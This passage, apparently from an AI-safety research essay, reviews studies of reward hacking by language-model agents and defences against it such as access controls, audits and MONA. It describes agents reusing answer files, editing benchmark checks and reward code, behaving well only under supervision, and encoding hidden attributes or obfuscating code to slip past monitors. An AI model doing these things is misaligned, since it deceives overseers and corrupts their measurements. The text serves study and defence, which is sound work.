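Longer tasks did not offer more protection either. Thaman linked up to seven tasks together, each depending on the results of the one before. Exploits were uncommon in chains of one or two tasks but became much more common at five, where the agent first had to produce something it could not check for itself. Thaman also made the honest solutions harder without changing the available shortcuts, which raised the typical number of commands in an honest solution from 12 to 23. All 13 models used exploits more often on the harder versions. A long sequence of steps protects against an exploit only if the exploit itself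 requires those steps, and lengthening only the honest solution makes the exploit easier by comparison.

### Repeating an exploit from memory

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model can remember its earlier attempts. They built Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a collection of text games in which the player can also use a simulated file system. They planted exploits in the files, such as the solution to a puzzle or a bug in the game's code, so that a program could detect every use without a human or another model judging.

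In one experiment, models played ten consecutive games of Wordle, a word-guessing game. A file held the answer, and the models kept everything from earlier games in their context, the text a model can consult as it works. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 such series. They often played several games before first using the file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Two other models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, never used it in this set-up.

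The models were not trained during these games, so the exploit persisted only because it was in the context. This explains much of the repetition, since after searching the folders once, the model can simply open the file at the location already written down. If a new series began with an empty context, the model would have to find the file again.

A language model can also use the earlier attempts in its context as a record of what it has tried, which makes its search directed even if each token is drawn at random. Unlike the recurrent network in gwern's example, it needs no special training to do this.

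Memory could also make a discovery count for more in training. If a developer trained a model on series of ten games, and the model found the file in the third game and used it in that game and every later one, a single rollout would contain eight rewarded uses of the exploit. Roth and colleagues did not test this, but they found that, for most models and games, exploits became more common as the games got harder. GRPO gives exploits the most weight on hard problems, because honest attempts at them seldom succeed.

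### Easy exploits in the gridworlds

Weak exploration can also keep a model using an exploit. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, reused the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small grid-based tests. In some of these tests, the agent receives a reward while a hidden score separately measures what the designer wanted. Çağatan and Zhao converted the grids to text and used GRPO, with groups of four rollouts, to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

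In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, and it earns reward for entering certain squares in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth on a single square. The two largest models got a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Before training, the models did badly on both measures and showed no comparable gap between them, so training produced the gap.

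Çağatan and Zhao argue that the models failed to explore because they were competent. They could read the grid well enough to find a nearby reward at once, and after that they never tried a full lap. In a related test, an instruction to consider unexplored areas only delayed the exploit, and a longer history of past moves did not prevent it. A small entropy bonus left the exploits in place, and one ten times larger made the models' output incoherent. The bonus encourages variety in individual tokens, but a lap requires the model to stick to a different plan for many moves.

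As with the StarCraft units that ran out of the battle, the exploit was easier to find than the intended task. But the evidence that exploration was the main problem is less convincing. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps in Boat Race without any training on the grids. Its hidden score was 48, but its visible reward was 24, barely more than the 22 that the trained models earned by stepping back and forth. A model that discovered the lap would therefore have gained little visible reward by switching to it.

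In the related Absent Supervisor test, a shortcut to the goal crosses a square that carries a visible penalty only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score counts the crossing as a violation either way. An agent maximises visible reward by going round the square when the supervisor is there and crossing it when the supervisor is not. Better exploration could therefore teach an agent to behave well only under supervision.

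### How rare tampering has been

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits, starting with flattery. They then gave it the chance to rewrite the code that computed its reward, which they had not trained it to do. The model rewrote the code in fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials.

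A 2024 model almost always left the code alone, even though it had access to it and the researchers had tried to lead it gradually from minor exploits to tampering. The low rate of tampering is reassuring about this model. It also shows that a model may know how to reach an exploit and seldom choose it, so human knowledge doesn't make every exploit likely.

The trials are less reassuring about exploration. They did not reinforce tampering, so they measured how often the model proposed it, not what would have happened if training had rewarded it. A behaviour can be very rare in such a test and still occur often enough in training to be reinforced. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, for example, 640,000 rollouts would contain about 64 instances.

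Later models have tampered more often, though in a different setting. Thaman defines tampering as changing the code or settings that measure an agent's performance, such as editing a checking script or adjusting a speed test so that a program looks faster. Tampering was the main type of exploit for o3, which used exploits of some kind in 11.8 per cent of cases, and one of the two main types for o1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These agents changed a benchmark's measurements, not the reward in their own training, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the 2024 result. The rates also don't show that the models were pursuing reward for its own sake, since editing the check also helps a model that aims only to pass it.

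In the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks, and Thaman puts the upper limit of the confidence interval at 1.3 per cent. On the harder versions, their rates were 1.8 and 1.2 per cent. Finding no exploits in a test of this size rules out frequent exploits, but not a lower rate that would still matter in training. If a model uses an exploit with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent attempts, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. For $p$ of 1 in 100,000, this chance falls below 5 per cent only after about 300,000 attempts.

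## Protections that do not depend on poor exploration

Turner's essay doesn't rely on random search being weak, but one of his comments under it does. He imagined that AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, could earn a huge reward from a glitch by performing 300 precise actions, and wrote that training would never find this in a realistic amount of time. That is true of random search, but a search that could recognise each correct action and save its progress would need only 300,000 tries on average if there were 1,000 possible actions at each step.

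Once exploration is good enough to find an exploit, people who hold the reward-as-reinforcement view need another reason to expect that training won't reinforce it. A developer might prevent the agent from reaching the exploit, rely on the agent to decline it, look for it before training, or train the agent in a way that doesn't reinforce the steps leading to it.

### Keeping the reward button away

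An exploring agent may press the reward button by accident early in training, and the reward would then make another press more likely. Turner proposes keeping the button away from the agent until it can model the effects of pressing it. He compares this to keeping cocaine out of a child's crib.

If an agent can't take an action, no count bonus or archive can make that action more likely. Access controls therefore don't weaken as exploration improves, provided they have no gaps. If ten commands can overwrite the score and the developer blocks nine of them, an agent that picks commands at random becomes ten times less likely to overwrite the score on any one attempt. But an agent that keeps a record of what it has tried will try each blocked command once and soon get to the tenth.

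A developer can sometimes block an exploit without knowing about it. If the lock's score is stored on a separate machine that the lock can't write to, the twelve-key overwrite fails, and so does every other key sequence that would have overwritten the score. This works because an agent has to reach a particular place to interfere with the reward signal, and the developer knows where it is.

Other flaws are harder to block. Nobody could have blocked the rope-jump bug in Montezuma's Revenge before GowU's search exposed it. When the reward itself is flawed, there may be no separate action to block, because the exploit uses the same actions as the task. The household robot has to open cabinets to put things away, so its developer can't lock the cabinets to stop it from hiding clutter there.

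In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) consider restrictions of this kind sensible but limited. The designer of an agent that manages a data centre can define a safe range of settings and let the agent act freely within it. To do this, the designer must know which actions are risky. It also helps if there are few ways to bring about any given result, but an agent with general use of a computer usually has many ways to do the same thing.

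Turner also intends the restriction to be temporary, because he expects a sufficiently reflective agent to choose not to press the button. Training can't confirm this while the agent can't reach the button.

### Declining to try

In the same discussion, Steve Byrnes explains why an agent might leave the button alone. Like Turner, he assumes that nobody will build an agent that tries everything. Designers would presumably build one that explores only when it wants to and looks ahead first. Such an agent could also refuse to try things that would change what it wants. Byrnes says he has likewise avoided cocaine all his life because he knows he would become addicted and doesn't want to be.

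Byrnes thinks early training could leave an agent wanting the task done. Such an agent may later work out that one situation would give it reward without doing the task, and that this reward would train it to want something else. If it still wants the task done, it has a reason to avoid that situation.

To decline an exploit, an agent must know that training will change it, already want something that the exploit would undermine, and recognise the exploit before trying it. It must also control its own exploration. Under epsilon-greedy with $\epsilon=0.1$ and 18 actions, an agent standing next to the button presses it by accident once in 180 decisions on average, whatever it wants. That is 5 or 6 presses in 1,000 decisions, so the agent would have to keep well away from the button. Go-Explore's search phase does not use a policy, so the agent cannot decline the exploit during that phase.

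Byrnes uses the term "incomplete exploration" for an agent that avoids a reward exploit because of its goals. Unlike an epsilon-greedy agent's failure to find an exploit, this avoidance doesn't depend on the number of attempts. The agent may be able to perform the exploit on its next attempt, but it won't as long as it keeps the same goals and control of its actions. This doesn't protect an agent that wants reward itself.

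Another commenter described a case where foresight could have the opposite effect. An agent likes raspberries but expects more reward for picking blueberries. If training strengthens the particular thoughts that led to reward, picking blueberries will make the agent want blueberries, so it should avoid them to preserve its liking for raspberries. If training instead selects whole policies by their total reward, a policy that refuses blueberries will lose to one that picks them, so the agent should pick blueberries to preserve that liking.

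Byrnes replied that his argument was mostly about model-based agents that learn continuously. He associated the opposite prediction with model-free methods that update at the end of each episode, which resemble those in Turner's essay. Deliberate avoidance may therefore be least reliable in the setting where Turner makes his main claim.

Byrnes argued that avoidance could succeed, but he did not offer it as a safety proposal. He worried that the same ability could let an agent resist training that its developers want.

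### Searching for the flaw first

Developers can also use efficient exploration to find exploits before training a policy. They can run a directed search against the reward, inspect the highest-scoring routes, and then repair the reward or discard the routes that use an exploit.

Repairing exploits as they appear, which Farquhar and colleagues call patching, assumes that someone will notice the bad behaviour, that a repair exists that doesn't ruin the agent, and that the developer can replace the faulty agent before it causes serious harm. An audit in a simulator makes timely replacement much easier because no deployed agent has learned the exploit yet, but it doesn't make the exploit easier to recognise or the repair easier to design.

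Reward exploits are difficult to recognise because an effective search produces strategies that people don't understand. Such a strategy may be a good one that nobody had thought of, like AlphaGo's famous move, or a bad one that the reward wrongly favours. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can't always tell which.

An audit that finds nothing can be very strong evidence that there is no exploit, or almost no evidence. With 1,000 attempts per audit, a search that resumes from the furthest stage it has reached will miss the twelve-key overwrite in fewer than one in a trillion audits, provided it can tell the stages apart. If the screen looks the same after every key, the search can't save its progress and will find the exploit in only about one in a trillion audits. A developer who doesn't know what the exploit looks like can't be sure which case applies.

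Most of Go-Explore's successful searches with shrunken screens used a bug called the treasure room curse. An auditor who inspected only the best routes from the version with game-specific cells would have missed it.

Repeating the audit gives some assurance, but only about the search itself. If 100 independent searches all miss an exploit, the chance that any one search finds it is probably below 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. This bound does not cover later training, because a pretrained model may produce behaviour that the search would almost never try, and a new opponent or a longer episode may create exploits that did not exist during the audit.

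How the developer responds to a discovered exploit also matters. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by sending ransomware, and a scanner that detects the malicious code. If the developer uses the scanner's output as a training signal, ordinary reinforcement learning may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Likewise, a search that is penalised for every exploit the developer can detect will favour exploits that escape detection. The developer can avoid this problem for a particular bug by fixing it so that exploiting it no longer earns reward.

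### Training each step on its own

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a training method meant to work even when nobody can detect the exploit. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action $a$ in state $s_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j\Bigr],$$

the immediate reward plus the discounted reward of everything that follows. MONA replaces the sum with an overseer's judgement:

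$$r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. In the policy-gradient version, the training program splits each rollout into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and updates the policy as usual. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by learning steps that look useful to the overseer.

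Suppose an agent has entered all twelve keys that overwrite the score. Under Q-learning, the reward would raise the value of the twelfth key, then the eleventh, and so on back to the first. Under MONA, the reward strengthens only the twelfth, so one lucky success is no longer enough to teach the exploit. The agent will now enter the twelfth key whenever it has entered the first eleven, but it enters those eleven no more often than before. If all eleven are departures from the greedy action, the agent enters them less than once in $10^{24}$ attempts at $\epsilon=0.1$.

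However, in a neural network, an update on the last step can still change what the agent does at earlier steps. And if the developer adds a novelty bonus to the immediate reward, each new stage on the way to the exploit earns some reward, at least until the bonus fades.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on sensor tampering in a gridworld called Camera Dropbox. The agent is in a four-by-four grid with two boxes and should push one of them into a hole in the corner. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, so it earns the most by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. For MONA's approval signal, the researchers used the value estimates of a policy that pushes in exactly one box.

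One experiment trained neural networks with PPO, ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the experiment's released data. Ordinary training ended with the exploit in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, these rates were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent.

Approval also affects what the agent tries, by guiding it towards the intended behaviour, so these figures alone don't show that the protection is independent of exploration. Farquhar and colleagues therefore began another set of runs with a policy that always used the exploit. Training with MONA stopped the agent from using the exploit and taught it the intended behaviour in about as many steps as training from scratch. Because these agents started out using the exploit, poor exploration can't explain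 the result.

The overseer's job was unusually easy in the gridworld, because the approval came from a policy that already did the task correctly. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent did the task less reliably. Letting it optimise over more steps restored some of its performance, but with too many steps the exploit returned. In a variant where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, the horizon could safely be longer when the exploit took more boxes. A developer who doesn't know how many steps an exploit takes has to choose the horizon cautiously.

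MONA can't prevent an exploit that fits into one step. If a step is a language model's whole response, a program that calls `sys.exit(0)` is rewarded immediately, and training reinforces it just as it would without MONA. MONA can also fail to prevent a longer exploit if its first steps happen to earn immediate reward or approval. It is most useful against exploits that require many unrewarded steps first, which are also the ones random exploration is least likely to find.

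### When approval depends on results

The overseer's approval must not pass the exploit's reward back to the earlier steps. Farquhar and colleagues showed how this can go wrong with a language model that handled invented loan applications. The model first summarised each application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time.

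Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA did not, except when the researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen model made from the summary. Approval then depended on the result, so it rewarded any summary that led to the right answer.

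An overseer who merely predicts results can cause the same problem. If the overseer doesn't foresee that an action will pay off, they give it no extra approval. If they see that it will pay off through cheating, they disapprove. In an interview with David Lindner, who worked on MONA, Daniel Filan pointed out that the danger arises when the overseer foresees the payoff but not the cheating, for instance when they correctly expect a company structure to be profitable but don't see that the profits will come from misconduct. Lindner thought this case less likely than the other two, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it.

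Lindner also acknowledged that one of the paper's results may have depended on a helpful overseer. In a programming task, the model wrote test cases and then code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write trivial tests, while MONA led it to write code that did better on tests it had not seen. Another language model graded the test cases, officially only for validity and correctness. Filan objected that trivial tests can be correct too, so MONA gave the model no clear reason to avoid them. Lindner replied that the grader probably also had a slight preference for thorough tests. The researchers had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

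### The cost in capability

MONA limits the agent to plans whose steps an overseer can recognize as worthwhile in advance. Farquhar and colleagues say that this will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training, and that AlphaGo's surprising move would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way. In their programming test, the MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better code, because the ordinarily trained agent had earned its extra reward by cheating. Where the reward is accurate, as in Go, earning less of it means performing worse.

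How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. If the approval equals the value function of the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is just as good. If it equals the value function of an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the action with the highest value under that function. How much better it could do is unclear. Filan proposed training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval, to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected people to be much better at judging good plans than at inventing them.

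Collecting approval also takes a lot of effort, and the developer has to decide how much the agent may do before the next judgement. Lindner suggests using the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. Longer steps leave more room for useful plans, but also for exploits that fit inside one step.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and fix reward exploits before the exploits did catastrophic harm. Lindner said the team had hoped to demonstrate the method on realistic tasks but had not managed to.

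Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with classifiers trained on example behaviour, a small step towards a more realistic overseer. In the best run, the agent never used the exploit, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have learned too little. Longer training could have improved its performance or led it to use the exploit.
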